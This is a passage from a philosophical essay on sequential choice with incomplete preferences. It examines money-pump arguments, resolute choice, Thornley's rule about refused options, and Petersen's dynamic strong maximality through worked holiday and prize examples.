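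Which requirement an agent violates depends on how she looks ahead. A cautious agent keeps A in the two-stage tree, although she could have taken B in a single choice, so she violates consequentialism. An agent who follows a splitting plan to the end gets A or B in both cases, so she satisfies consequentialism. But once she has planned on B, she no longer treats A− as open to her at the second node, which violates consistency in subtrees.

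Gustafsson notes that his own principle, Decision-Tree Separability, is weaker than what he calls Hammond's Normal-Form Consequentialism, so he would need a stronger premise to borrow Hammond's conclusion. In later work, Hammond again derives complete and transitive preferences from conditions on planning in decision trees, this time in terms of avoiding regrettable consequences. A defender of gaps can answer that changing the shape of a tree may change what an agent is permitted to do without making her worse off. The agent who keeps A in one tree and takes B in another has paid nobody and prefers neither result to the other.

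### Seidenfeld and Rabinowicz on ties

Teddy Seidenfeld and Rabinowicz debated at length whether options that are tied at a later node must also be interchangeable in a plan. Their debate was about independence rather than completeness, and about ties rather than gaps, but it shows how much depends on how one treats a node where the agent could go either way.

Seidenfeld defended dynamic substitution, the principle that an acceptable plan stays acceptable when an equally good option replaces the one it prescribes at some node. He showed that an agent who uses backward induction but violates independence must violate this principle, and concluded that foresight could not make her coherent. Critics answered that dynamic substitution was too close to independence to support independence, so he tried to prove dynamic substitution separately. In his proof, two plans differ only at one node, where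 they prescribe equally good options. Since both options are acceptable at that node, he inferred that both plans are acceptable at the start, provided the only other plan is worse.

Rabinowicz gives a counterexample. An agent has an 11 per cent chance of reaching a node where she can choose between a gamble with a 10/11 chance of 5 million dollars and a sure sum that she finds exactly as good, perhaps 650,000 dollars. If she doesn't reach the node, she gets nothing. At the start, planning to gamble gives her a 10 per cent chance of 5 million, while planning to take the sure sum gives her an 11 per cent chance of 650,000, and she prefers the first. Only the plan to gamble is acceptable, even though she is indifferent between the options at the node where the plans differ.

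The counterexample, like splitting, assumes that she would carry out whichever plan she adopted. Seidenfeld does not seem to accept this, so Rabinowicz also considers the case without that assumption. If she expects to choose at random, she can't expect to complete either plan, so neither is feasible and the proof still fails. One could instead count a plan as feasible if she *might* complete it, and value it by the chances of each outcome if she started it. Both plans then offer a 5 per cent chance of 5 million and a 5.5 per cent chance of 650,000, so both are acceptable and the first step of the proof works.

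But the value of a plan now depends on which other options are available later. The holidaymaker's plan to go on and take B would be worth 4.5 and 8 if a coin might send her to A−, but 0 and 12 if the travel agent withdrew the offer of A−. Seidenfeld's proof also assumes that one fixed ranking of plans underlies all the agent's choices, which Rabinowicz argues is no longer plausible.

Seidenfeld replied that Rabinowicz had neglected the assumption that preferences are stable. He argued that if an agent uses backward induction and ranks the two whole plans differently, she cannot remain indifferent between the options at every node. Rabinowicz (2000) responded in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*. Gustafsson cites both men's 2000 papers when he discusses the objection that a known tie-breaking rule makes precaution unnecessary.

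It is harder to accuse the holidaymaker of instability, because her gap between A− and B can be the same before and after she gives up A. At the start, she has a reason to avoid the plan that leads to A−, because she prefers A, but no such reason to avoid the plan that leads to B, so the second plan can be acceptable when the first is not.

### What foresight can secure

Foresight by itself protects an agent with gaps when she can predict a definite result and can end the offers by refusing. Her prediction can rest on either a strict preference or a reliable habit. In longer decision trees, where refusing one offer leads to another, she can still find a way to avoid paying by using a well-chosen habit or the splitting procedure.

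An agent who plans by splitting may still not carry out her plan. Suppose the holidaymaker has used splitting, planned to take B, and given up A. If she applies the procedure afresh at the second node, only A− and B are left, and she may choose either. A− was unacceptable at the start because it was worse than A, but the procedure no longer considers A. She correctly foresaw that A− would be a loss and B would not, but this gives her no preference for B over A− when she chooses between them.

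## Keeping to a plan and remembering refused options

Once the holidaymaker has given up A for B, her preferences among the holidays she can still get don't give her a reason to refuse A−. Any reason to refuse it has to come from something else, which could be the plan she made at the start or the fact that she could have kept A. She might follow her plan and keep B because she set out to get it, or she might remember that she refused A and reject A− because it is worse than A.

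### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the theory of resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He treats a person who decides over time as a series of selves, one for each point of choice. In a passage that Jaffray quotes, McClennen writes that such a person can achieve "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves". Jaffray treats simple obedience to the first self's plan as only one form this cooperation can take.

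Jaffray also asks why the later selves should cooperate. If each self does what it likes best, given what it expects later selves to do, the result is sophisticated choice. But the selves of one person share many interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another, which should make cooperation easier.

If an agent's preferences are cyclic, her later selves have good reason to abandon her plan. In Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump, an agent who planned to keep A would have to refuse C at the last node, although she prefers C to A. The holidaymaker in the four-offer pump can keep to her plan more easily. If she plans to refuse every offer and keep A, her only alternative at node 4 is B−, which she doesn't prefer to A.

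The same holds in any tree without chance nodes. Suppose she plans for a result to which she prefers no other in the tree. Her later choices only remove options, so she never reaches a node that offers something she prefers to the planned result. A finite tree always contains such a result if her strict preferences are transitive. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A may have none, because she may prefer another result to whichever one she plans for.

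Chance events can make a person want to abandon her plan even if her preferences are complete. Rabinowicz's agent, for example, plans at the start to gamble for 5 million dollars but later prefers a certain million. So the advantage of gaps over cycles is clearest in trees like the four-offer pump, where the outcome depends only on the agent's choices.

### Five versions that Gustafsson rejects

Gustafsson thinks that resolute choice loses its appeal once its defenders explain how a plan is supposed to govern later choices. He finds six explanations in the literature and rejects five of them for the following reasons:

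- *The Counter-Preferential Approach.* The agent follows her plan even when she prefers not to. But her preferences already cover everything she cares about, so it is irrational to choose against them.
- *The Revision Approach.* Adopting a plan changes her preferences, so that she prefers to carry it out. But if she must give up her original preferences to avoid exploitation, that counts against those preferences.
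- *The Constraint Approach.* Once she has adopted a plan, she is unable to depart from it. But people can usually depart from their plans, and a way of tying her own hands, like Odysseus at the mast, would be an extra option that the original tree does not contain.
- *The Second-Order Approach.* Her preferences among the holidays stay the same, but a higher-level preference for steadfastness motivates her to follow the plan. But if she cares about steadfastness, it belongs among her ordinary preferences from the start.
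- *The Fine-Grained Approach.* She cares whether she reaches a result by sticking to her plan, so "A, as planned" and "A, against the plan" count as different results. But it seems irrational to care about an old plan for its own sake when the reasons for adopting it no longer apply.

The philosopher David Gauthier has defended choosing against one's preferences because a person who carries out her plan can do better than if she had never adopted it. Gustafsson, citing Michael Bratman, answers that this comparison is no longer relevant when she acts, because she is then choosing between following the plan and something she prefers to it. The holidaymaker doesn't need Gauthier's defence, because she could get nothing she prefers by abandoning her plan.

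One might also defend the Revision Approach specifically for gaps, on the grounds that the holidaymaker may not have finished comparing A− with B and can reasonably settle on a preference when she has to choose. Gustafsson replies that, on his dispositional account of preference, an unfinished comparison is not yet a gap. If she has a real gap and must revise it to avoid paying, he counts the gap as irrational.

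### The Conservative Approach

The remaining version is the Conservative Approach, under which an agent who has adopted a plan follows it unless she prefers to deviate. Gustafsson takes this approach from Rabinowicz, whose splitting procedure assumes that agents behave this way. The approach doesn't help someone with cyclic preferences in the Upfront Money Pump, because she would abandon her plan of keeping A as soon as she was offered C.

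Keeping to a plan works much better for the holidaymaker. In the single-souring pump, she can plan to give up A and take B. At the second node, she doesn't prefer A− to B, so she carries out the plan. In the four-offer pump, she can plan to refuse every offer, and she keeps refusing because she never prefers what she is offered to A.

The Conservative Approach needs a separate rule for choosing plans. If the agent had adopted the plan of giving up A and then taking A−, the approach would hold her to it, because she doesn't prefer B to A−. So she must first compare all the results she can reach from the start and, by maximality, exclude any plan that leads to A−.

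Whether this answers the money-pump argument depends on whether keeping to the plan is a habit or a requirement of rationality. A habit of keeping to the plan is enough to save her money and is compatible with Separability, but it doesn't block the derivation of Precaution, which applies whatever she expects to do. Gustafsson could still say that she kept her money by choosing irrationally.

Gustafsson concedes that if the Conservative Approach is a requirement of rationality, it blocks his money-pump argument for completeness. He derives Precaution by blaming the loss on giving up A, since Separability rules out blaming it on taking A−. But if the holidaymaker gave up A while planning to take B, the Conservative Approach makes it irrational to take A−, and giving up A need not be irrational. The requirement also blocks his arguments that rely on the milder, dominance form of backward induction.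 He finds it unclear whether Rabinowicz would treat the approach as a requirement. Rabinowicz stresses only that it is rational for an agent to *expect* to keep to her plan.

A restricted form of Precaution still holds even then. If the holidaymaker gives up A with no idea what she will do next, she departs from no plan when she takes A−. The derivation therefore still applies to her, and it implies that she should have kept A. This restricted principle is easy to accept, because it requires only that she have a plan before she gives up something secure. It doesn't require her to pay in the four-offer pump if she starts with a suitable plan.

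Gustafsson objects that it is hard to see why it would be irrational to depart from a plan one doesn't prefer to follow. Suppose the holidaymaker planned to keep A and has reached node 4. At the start, she did not prefer ending with A to ending with B−. She rejected the plan that leads to B− only because another plan would have given her B. She can no longer get B, so that reason no longer applies. Gustafsson concludes that it isn't irrational to take B− at node 4, although doing so makes her earlier refusal of B look irrational.

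Gustafsson is right that nothing about the two remaining holidays favours A. But nothing about them favours B− either, and a defender of the Conservative Approach claims only that the plan settles the choice when the holidays' merits do not. The two sides disagree about where someone goes wrong if she refuses B in order to keep A and then takes B−. Gustafsson thinks her mistake is refusing B, while a defender of the Conservative Approach thinks it is changing her mind. The second diagnosis seems more natural, but its defenders need to explain why changing one's mind unprompted is irrational.

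### Thornley's rule about refused options

Elliott Thornley proposes a rule that doesn't rely on plans. An agent does not choose an option if she strictly prefers one she previously turned down. Giving up a holiday she already has counts as turning it down.

This rule stops the single-souring pump even if the holidaymaker doesn't foresee the second offer and so has no plan for it. Suppose she swaps A for B, expecting no further offers, and the travel agent then offers to return the mountain week for 10 euros (A−). She has already turned down A, and she prefers A to A−, so she refuses and keeps B.

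Thornley's rule also gives her more freedom than the Conservative Approach does. Suppose the travel agent unexpectedly offers to return the mountain week for free, or offers a week by the sea that she can't rank against either of the others. If she planned on a week in the city, the Conservative Approach requires her to keep the city week, since she doesn't prefer the new offer. Thornley's rule lets her change her mind as often as she likes, as long as she doesn't end up with something worse than an option she has refused.

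Thornley argues that the rule never requires an agent to act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can reason backwards from them. Transitivity ensures that she never prefers an excluded option to a permitted one. Suppose the rule excludes Y because she refused X, which she prefers to Y. If she prefers Y to Z, then by transitivity she also prefers X to Z, so the rule excludes Z too.

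If a trader doesn't know what offers are coming, the rule may end up forbidding every option. Suppose the holidaymaker swaps A for B, the city week is then cancelled, and the travel agent can offer only A− or A−−. She prefers A to both, so the rule forbids both, even though it would be sensible to take A−. If she had foreseen the cancellation, she would have kept A. A trader who can't foresee such things needs an exception to the rule for cases in which it forbids every remaining option.

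The rule also has to be limited to a single series of offers. Otherwise, someone who turned down a cheap room last summer could not take any room this summer if all of them were worse than the one she refused, which would be absurd. It may not always be clear where one series ends and another begins.

Chance events create a different problem. Jaffray discusses a minimal form of cooperation, which he calls justifiable choice. Each of the agent's selves promises only to make moves that belong to at least one undominated plan. A plan is dominated if another available plan gives at least as much whatever happens and more in at least one case. This prevents money pumps, but Jaffray shows that the agent can still end up following a dominated plan, because her moves may belong to different undominated plans.

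Something similar can happen to an agent who follows Thornley's rule. On the two scales used earlier, A scores 10 and 5, and B scores 0 and 12. Suppose a week in a lakeside town, D, scores 6 and 9. The holidaymaker can take D or let the travel agent toss a coin, after which she chooses between A and B whichever way it lands. She has gaps between D and A and between D and B, so the rule lets her take either one after refusing D. But if she would take A after heads and B after tails, her average scores before the toss are 5 and 8.5, both lower than D's.

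To avoid this, she has to remember more than which holidays she refused. She could plan to take A whichever way the coin lands, and keep to that plan. Petersen's rule, dynamic strong maximality, also works by comparing plans rather than by keeping a list of refused options.

### What foresight has to add

Thornley's rule doesn't stop the holidaymaker from forgoing a sure gain. In the single-sweetening case, she can keep A at the first node and so miss the later offer of A+. This doesn't break the rule, because she hasn't refused any options before that node.

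There is little to criticise if the agent didn't know about the second offer, but she has no such excuse if she did. In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley compares an agent who didn't know to someone who fails to buy a lottery ticket that, unknown to him, would have won.

But knowing about the offer may not be enough to require her to go on. Suppose she expects a fair coin to settle her choice between A+ and B at the second node. A scores 10 and 5, A+ scores 11 and 6, and B scores 0 and 12, so going on averages 5.5 and 9. That is worse than A on the first score and better on the second, so she has a gap between keeping A and going on, and she may still keep A. If she reasons in this way, she has to go on only if her chance of ending with A+ is at least 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

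She needs to recognise that getting A+ is up to her. Thornley therefore adds a forward-looking policy. If she will later be able to settle on some option, she does not settle for anything she strictly disprefers to it. Since she could later get A+, she gives up A and ends with A+ or B, neither of which is worse than A.

Gustafsson's precautionary backward induction gives the same answer here. Under his rule, keeping A is irrational because going on could lead to A+, which is better than A, or to B, which is not worse. The cautious agent therefore gets the benefit of the sweetening without having to predict whether she will take A+ or B.

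The four-offer pump can be treated in the same way. At node 1, the holidaymaker has refused nothing, so Thornley's backward-looking rule alone would let her pay 10 euros for A− immediately. But suppose the rule is a requirement of rationality and she uses it to predict her later choices:

- At node 4, she has already refused B, so she can't take B−. She keeps A.
- At node 3, she can take B or go on to A, and she has a gap between them.
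- At node 2, she has already refused A−, so she can't pay the larger fee for A−−. She goes on.
- At node 1, paying gives her A−, while refusing leads to A or B. She prefers A to A−, and B is not worse than A−.

Under Thornley's rule, precautionary backward induction requires her to refuse the first fee. In the original argument, she paid it as a precaution because she might later take A−− or B−. Thornley's rule rules out those later choices, which separability allowed, so caution alone doesn't cause the loss.

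Thornley later combined the backward-looking and forward-looking policies in a broader rule, which he called Caprice in the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*. An agent that follows Caprice rules out a series of trades if another available series leads to something that scores at least as high on each of the agent's utility functions and higher on at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the rest. The policy about refused options follows from this rule.

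Thornley borrowed the name from the philosopher Brian Weatherson's rule for agents with several probability functions instead of one. Weatherson's *Decision making with imprecise probabilities* is about such agents. *Decision Making Under Indeterminacy* also uses the name for one of two rules that connect indeterminate states of mind with action, the other being Randomize.

Caprice also works with Thornley's suggestion that a trader treat uncertain offers as lotteries. Suppose the holidaymaker is certain she would take A+ if it were offered, but thinks the travel agent is only 50% likely to offer it. The averages for going on are again 5.5 and 9, so she may keep A. This time she is uncertain about someone else's choice, and she doesn't give up a sure gain by keeping A.

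John Wentworth objected that an agent following Caprice gradually completes its preferences, because each choice across a gap adds a new preference. Thornley replied that the agent's preferences would become complete only after it had chosen from a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* raised a similar worry about dynamic strong maximality.

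The holidaymaker's trades partly fit Wentworth's description. After she has given up A, she refuses to swap B for A−, as if she preferred B. But she would still be willing to take A back. If another travel agent later offered her only B and A−, she could take either, whereas someone indifferent between A and B would always take B. This difference lasts only if she stops counting old refusals when a series of offers ends. If she kept counting them, her behaviour would show fewer and fewer of the gaps in her preferences.

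### What could make a plan binding

The Conservative Approach implies that a plan can make it irrational to take A− even though the holidaymaker doesn't prefer B. This may be because planning to take B gives her a reason to take it.

In *Are Intentions Reasons?*, Broome (2001) argues that intentions are not reasons. He relies on what he calls the bootstrapping objection, which he credits to Bratman. Suppose a person has no reason for or against some act and decides to do it. If her intention were a reason, the balance of reasons would now favour the act, so she ought to do it. Broome finds it implausible that she ought to do it merely because she has decided to.

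The holidaymaker's case is different, because her reasons for the two holidays don't favour either overall. A small additional reason wouldn't help her much, since a gap can remain when one option improves slightly. A− scores 9 and 4, and B scores 0 and 12. For her to prefer B to A−, keeping to her plan would have to be worth at least 9 points on the first scale, or 90 euros. But then she would also turn down an unexpected 80 euros for a trivial departure from her plan. The same problem arises for the Fine-Grained Approach if she cares about plans in the way she cares about money. The Conservative Approach avoids it, because it allows her to depart from her plan whenever she prefers to.

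Broome does think that intentions are essential to managing one's life. In his view, their force comes from requirements that a person's mental states be consistent. These requirements are strict, but they don't show that what she intends is justified. If the holidaymaker intends to spend the week in the city and also decides to spend it in the mountains, something is wrong with having both intentions together.

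But she can remove the inconsistency by dropping her intention to go to the city, and then take A−. Consistency at each moment doesn't require her to keep the same intention from one moment to the next. The Conservative Approach must therefore also require that an agent keep an intention unless she has a reason to give it up.

Bratman's work on planning suggests why such a requirement might be reasonable. People have limited time to deliberate, and they need to coordinate what they do now with what they and others will do later. A plan they reconsidered at every step would help little with either. Stability is especially valuable at a gap, because reconsidering doesn't settle the question and gives the holidaymaker another chance to drift from A to A−.

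These are good reasons to be the kind of person who keeps to her plans, but it is less clear that they make any single departure irrational. Gustafsson can accept that plan-keeping is useful, just as he accepts that incomplete preferences might be useful, and still ask what is wrong with taking A− at the second node. But he uses Bratman's point about outdated reasons to argue against keeping plans that the agent now prefers to abandon. The holidaymaker has no such preference, so one can agree with Bratman about those cases and still expect her to carry out her plan.

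Ruth Chang gives the will a larger role. In *Commitment, Reasons, and the Will* (2013), she argues that people can create reasons through what she calls internal commitments, typically in loving relationships. In one example, Harry is 50 dollars short for a Broadway ticket. Whether someone has a reason to give him the money depends partly on whether he is a stranger or, say, a friend or lover. Chang uses such cases to ask what being committed to someone adds.

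A promise creates a reason because there is already a norm that people should keep their promises, but Chang thinks that an internal commitment is itself the source of the reason. This is close to what Broome finds implausible. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang grants that a power to create reasons by willing seems mysterious, and argues that appeals to social practices, principles, interests or values don't adequately explain it.

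In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) applies this picture to options on a par, where the reasons a person already has don't settle the choice. Someone choosing between law and the clarinet might commit herself to music, and her commitment could then give her a reason to refuse a slightly better offer from the law firm. This plausibly describes how people live with such choices. But the Conservative Approach is also meant to cover ordinary plans, such as a package holiday, and few people commit themselves to those in this sense.

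Commitment also risks conceding the critic's point. If committing herself to the clarinet makes the musician prefer it to the law, she no longer has a preferential gap between the two, and Gustafsson could object as he does to the Revision Approach.

Thornley's rule avoids this risk and doesn't require the will to create reasons. When the holidaymaker refuses A−, she relies on the preference for A over A− that she has had all along. She doesn't have to start preferring the city to the mountains. However, someone who accepts Separability will deny that a preference for A should matter once A is no longer available.

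## Dynamic strong maximality and its theorems

Under Thornley's rule, the holidaymaker remembers which holidays she has refused, whereas under Sami Petersen's rule, dynamic strong maximality (DSM), she remembers which plans she ruled out when she compared them. So a plan that was unacceptable at the start doesn't become acceptable just because the option that beat it is no longer available. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* builds DSM on two earlier ideas: a consistency condition for incomplete preferences and a rule for choosing once from a set of options.

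### Suzumura consistency

The economist Kotaro Suzumura proposed the consistency condition in 1976. Preferences are Suzumura consistent if no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. In symbols, if X₁ ≿ X₂, X₂ ≿ X₃, …, Xₙ₋₁ ≿ Xₙ, then Xₙ ⊁ X₁.

Every transitive agent meets this condition, and so do some agents whose preferences are not transitive. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that transitivity is too demanding for someone whose preferences may be incomplete, because it can require her to rank options she cannot compare. His example is a teacher who knows her students' marks only within a range.

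| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher counts one student as better at a subject only if the two ranges don't overlap. She ranks Ann above Bob, because Ann is better at maths and not clearly worse at English. She ranks Bob and Carol equal, because each is better at one subject. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, so she leaves that pair unranked. Transitivity would require her to rank Ann above Carol. Bradley thinks she may do so but isn't irrational if she doesn't. Suzumura consistency allows her to leave the pair unranked but not to rank Ann and Carol equal, since Ann ≻ Bob ∼ Carol ∼ Ann would be a cycle containing a strict preference.

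This weaker condition also helps the small-improvement argument. Someone who rejects PI-transitivity can say that the person choosing a career is indifferent between Law and Clarinet. But if her preferences are Suzumura consistent, she then can't prefer Clarinet to Law+ or be indifferent between them. Since she doesn't prefer Law+ to Clarinet either, she has a gap between those two. So the argument still shows that she has a gap in at least one place, either between Law and Clarinet or between Law+ and Clarinet.

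Bradley cites two further results from Bossert and Suzumura. An agent can extend her preferences to complete and transitive ones, without overturning any ranking she already has, if and only if she is Suzumura consistent. And if her preferences are already complete, Suzumura consistency implies that they are transitive. Suzumura consistency is therefore weaker than transitivity only for agents with incomplete preferences.

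### Strong maximality

An agent with preferences like the teacher's needs a choice rule that can handle them. Suppose the teacher has one prize to give. Maximality excludes Bob, because she prefers Ann to him, and permits both Ann and Carol, because she doesn't prefer anyone to either of them. Bradley thinks this is wrong because the teacher regards Bob and Carol as equally deserving, so if Bob is excluded, Carol should be too.

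His own rule, strong maximality, permits an option only if the agent prefers nothing in the set to it, or to anything linked to it by a chain of indifference within the set. She can apply it by elimination:

1. Drop every option to which she prefers another.
2. Drop every remaining option that she finds equal to a dropped one.
3. Repeat the second step until nothing more drops out.

Bob is ruled out first, then Carol, so the teacher must give the prize to Ann. If Bob had not been a candidate, the teacher could have given it to either Ann or Carol.

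Bradley considers the objection that his rule covertly reintroduces the transitivity of indifference, and he hopes the elimination procedure will ease this worry. But the procedure always gives the same results as the original definition, so it won't persuade someone who thinks Carol should keep her chance. That person has to accept that the teacher can consider two students equally deserving even though only one of them is a permissible choice for the prize.

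Bradley proves that, with finitely many options, strong maximality always leaves at least one if and only if the agent is Suzumura consistent. To see why consistency is necessary, suppose that X ≿ Y, Y ≿ Z, and Z ≻ X. Then X drops out because Z is better. Y drops out because it is worse than or equal to X, and Z drops out because it is worse than or equal to Y, so no options remain.

He also proves that if preferences are transitive, strong maximality and ordinary maximality permit exactly the same options. The holidaymaker's preferences are transitive, so the refinement makes no difference for her.

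### Adding the earlier comparison

Neither version of maximality takes account of how an agent reached her present position. At the second node of the single-souring tree, the holidaymaker has a gap between A− and B, so both rules permit A−. Petersen's dynamic rule adds a second clause. A plan is permissible at a node if and only if:

- (a) it is strongly maximal among the plans still available there, and
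- (b) no other plan that passes (a) was more choiceworthy at an earlier point.

"More choiceworthy" in (b) has to refer to the earlier comparison of all the plans together. If it only meant that she preferred one plan to the other, (b) would not exclude A− at the second node, because she never preferred B to A−. The two plans differ in that only the plan to take B was acceptable at the start, when A was available. Let SM(n) be the set of plans that are strongly maximal at node n. Then (b) excludes a plan p at n if some other plan q in SM(n) was in SM(m) at an earlier node m, and p was not.

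In a tree without chance events, DSM is equivalent to selecting, from the plans that are acceptable now, those that have been acceptable the longest. This is because an acceptable plan stays acceptable for as long as she can still carry it out, since moving through the tree only removes competing plans. There is always at least one such plan, so DSM always leaves her a permissible choice. Thornley's rule can leave her without one when only A− and A−− remain, whereas DSM would have her take A−.

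The three trees come out as follows.

| Tree | Results she could reach | Acceptable at the start | Where clause (b) matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-souring | A, A−, B | A, B | Second node: excludes A− |
| Single-sweetening | A, A+, B | A+, B | Nowhere |
| Precaution (four offers) | A−, A−−, B, B−, A | A, B | Node 4: excludes B− |

In the single-souring tree, she may keep A, or give it up and take B. In the single-sweetening tree, she has to give up A at the first node because she prefers A+ to it, and she may then take either A+ or B. Here this result follows from comparing all the plans before the first choice, whereas Thornley needed a separate forward-looking policy to get it.

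In the four-offer tree, both acceptable plans begin by refusing to pay the two fees. At node 3 she may take B or refuse it, even if she had planned otherwise, because the plans that end in A and in B are both still acceptable. The Conservative Approach would hold her to the plan she had adopted. If she refuses B, she reaches node 4 with only A and B− left and no preference between them. She then keeps A, because the plan to keep A has been acceptable from the start, while the plan to take B− was unacceptable as long as she could get B. If she follows the rule, she therefore ends with A or B and pays nothing.

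### Two proofs for trees without chance events

Petersen states his main results as six propositions. The first covers an agent who doesn't look ahead. If she is Suzumura consistent and applies strong maximality to each offer as it comes, no series of offers can force her into a loss, as long as no chance events are involved.

To force an agent to trade X₀ for X₁, an exploiter has to make X₁ her only acceptable option. If those are her only two options, she must prefer X₁ to X₀. If he forces every trade in a series, she prefers X₁ to X₀, X₂ to X₁, and so on to the last thing she gets, Xₙ. If the series left her with a loss, she would also prefer X₀ to Xₙ, and her preferences would form a cycle, which Suzumura consistency rules out. If a pump involves a trade across a preferential gap, she has the option of refusing.

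This result is consistent with Gustafsson's four-offer pump, which forces a payment only from someone who looks ahead and takes precautions. A myopic holidaymaker would refuse both fees, since she prefers A to A− and to A−−. She could end with A, B or B−, so in this tree she avoids the fee that the cautious agent pays for the mountain week. But the first proposition doesn't protect her against non-forcing pumps, and in the single-souring tree she may still go from A to B to A−.

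The second proposition removes that danger. It concerns naive choice with DSM, where the agent may pick a plan afresh at each node. If the tree has no chance events, then at any node she reaches this way, continuing a plan is acceptable if and only if the whole plan was acceptable at the start.

The first half of the proof concerns a plan that was acceptable at the start. Strong maximality excludes an option only because of something else in the set, and the set of remaining results only shrinks as the agent moves through the tree. No new option can therefore exclude the plan, so it satisfies clause (a) at every node along its path. It also satisfies clause (b), since no earlier comparison excluded it.

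For the other half, suppose a plan q was unacceptable at the start but now satisfies clause (a). The agent reached the present node by following some plan p that was acceptable at the start, and by the first half, p still satisfies (a). Since p was acceptable at the start and q was not, clause (b) excludes q.

So an agent who chooses this way can reach every result that was strongly maximal at the start, and no others. She never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain, which is what Petersen means by "opportunistic." Any opportunistic agent is also unexploitable, so Petersen only has to prove that the agent is opportunistic. She does not need to know how she will settle her gaps later, a requirement that caused difficulty for every method based on prediction.

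### Why foresight needs the rule as well

According to Petersen's fourth proposition, an agent who predicts her own choices may do worse than one who does not. Suzumura consistency does not guarantee that an agent will be opportunistic if she combines backward induction with strong maximality and uses the splitting procedure where several choices are acceptable.

A fourth student, Dan, shows how this can go wrong. His marks lie between 60 and 85 in maths and between 50 and 62 in English. The teacher's method ranks Bob above Dan, because Bob is better at English and their maths ranges overlap. Ann overlaps with Dan in both subjects, so the teacher leaves Ann and Dan unranked. She prefers Ann to Bob and Bob to Dan, with a gap between Ann and Dan. These preferences are not transitive, but they are Suzumura consistent.

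Suppose the teacher can give the prize to Dan today or wait until tomorrow, when she can give it to Ann or Bob. She reasons backwards. Tomorrow she would choose Ann, so today she compares Ann with Dan. She can't rank them, so she may give the prize to Dan. But she thinks Bob deserves it more than Dan, and she could have waited and given it to Bob. She never compared Dan with Bob, because she knew she would not choose Bob tomorrow.

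Petersen attributes the failure to two causes. First, backward induction compares options locally, each only with the predicted result of the others. Second, strong maximality violates Set Expansion, the condition that if two options are both acceptable in a small set, then in a larger set containing it either both are acceptable or neither is. Ann and Dan are both acceptable when they are the only options, but when Bob is added, only Ann remains acceptable of the two.

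With transitive preferences, the teacher would rank Ann above Dan and avoid this mistake. For agents with transitive preferences, like the holidaymaker, splitting picks out good plans in trees without chance events, but it doesn't ensure that they follow those plans.

DSM deals with both problems. When the teacher applies it at the first node, she considers all three possible results and rules out Dan because there is a plan that ends with Bob. When the holidaymaker applies it at the second node of the single-souring tree, they rule out A− because of the earlier comparison. Petersen's fifth proposition generalises this by showing that, in a tree without chance events, a Suzumura consistent agent who uses backward induction with DSM, and splits where necessary, always reaches a strongly maximal result.

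### Chance events

Once chance events enter the tree, a plan has to specify what the agent will do in each case that could arise. Petersen draws on Bradley's later work to represent the agent's preferences by a set of desirability functions, much like the holidaymaker's two scales, and assumes that her probabilities are precise. The third proposition then extends the guarantee for naive choice with DSM, on three conditions:

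- *Material Planning.* On each function, the value of a plan at a chance node is the average of the values of what would follow, weighted by probability.
- *Preference Stability.* The agent ranks any two plans in the same way at every node where she can compare them.
- *Plan-Independent Probabilities.* The probability of an event does not depend on what she plans to do after it.

Under these conditions, a plan that is acceptable at the start cannot become unacceptable merely because a coin has landed heads. Suppose it did, because the agent now prefers another way of continuing after heads. At the start, she could have put that continuation into the plan and left the rest unchanged. The new plan would have had a higher average, so the original plan would not have been acceptable. Material Planning excludes agents like Rabinowicz's gambler, who changes her mind because of the way she evaluates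 risk and would still do so if her preferences were complete.

The condition on probabilities excludes cases in which someone predicts the agent's later behaviour and acts on the prediction. Suppose a hotel gives its last room to a guest it expects to tip 10 euros, and its staff are good at predicting who will tip. Before the holidaymaker arrives, her best plan is to tip, because that plan gives her a better chance of getting the room. Once she has the room, she would rather keep the 10 euros. A naive agent therefore starts with the plan to tip and later abandons it. Clause (b) can't prevent this, because the plan to tip no longer satisfies clause (a) at the last node. Petersen points out that naive agents with complete preferences need the same restriction.

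The sixth proposition holds even when probabilities depend on plans. If an agent uses backward induction with DSM, then given Material Planning and Preference Stability, a plan is permissible at one node if and only if its continuation is permissible at the next. Petersen's example of a problem with plan-dependent probabilities is Sequential Transparent Newcomb, devised by Brian Skyrms and Gerard Rothfus.

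The agent acts as she planned, but she may not get the best result in the tree. The holidaymaker foresees that she would not tip, so she doesn't count tipping among the plans she can carry out, and she will probably not get the room. Petersen acknowledges that in the general case his agent implements the best *feasible* plans. An agent with complete preferences who reasons backwards loses the room in the same way, so the loss is no argument for completeness. A resolute agent would tip and get the room. Petersen gives no formal proofs for resolute choice, because a resolute agent by construction never carries out a plan that was worse from an earlier point of view.

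### Changing plans after the toss

The propositions concern which plans remain acceptable, and a naive agent may switch from one acceptable plan to another. Switching is harmless in trees without chance events, because every acceptable plan leads to a good result, but it can cost her money in trees with them.

Suppose the travel agent offers the holidaymaker a mystery ticket. He will toss a coin, and the ticket will give her A+ after heads and B+ after tails. If she refuses, he tosses the same coin anyway, and she then chooses between A and B. On the two scales used earlier, where A scores 10 and 5 and B scores 0 and 12, her plans have these averages:

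| Plan | Scale 1 | Scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the ticket | 6 | 9.5 |
| Refuse, then take A either way | 10 | 5 |
| Refuse, then take B either way | 0 | 12 |
| Refuse, then take A after heads and B after tails | 5 | 8.5 |
| Refuse, then take B after heads and A after tails | 5 | 8.5 |

The first three plans are acceptable. DSM excludes the other two, since the ticket is better than them on both scales. But suppose she refuses the ticket, intending to take A either way. If the coin lands heads, she takes A as planned. If it lands tails, she reconsiders and takes B. The two clauses permit this because taking B after tails is part of the acceptable plan of taking B either way. Someone disposed to act like this ends up 10 euros short however the coin lands, with A instead of A+ after heads or B instead of B+ after tails.

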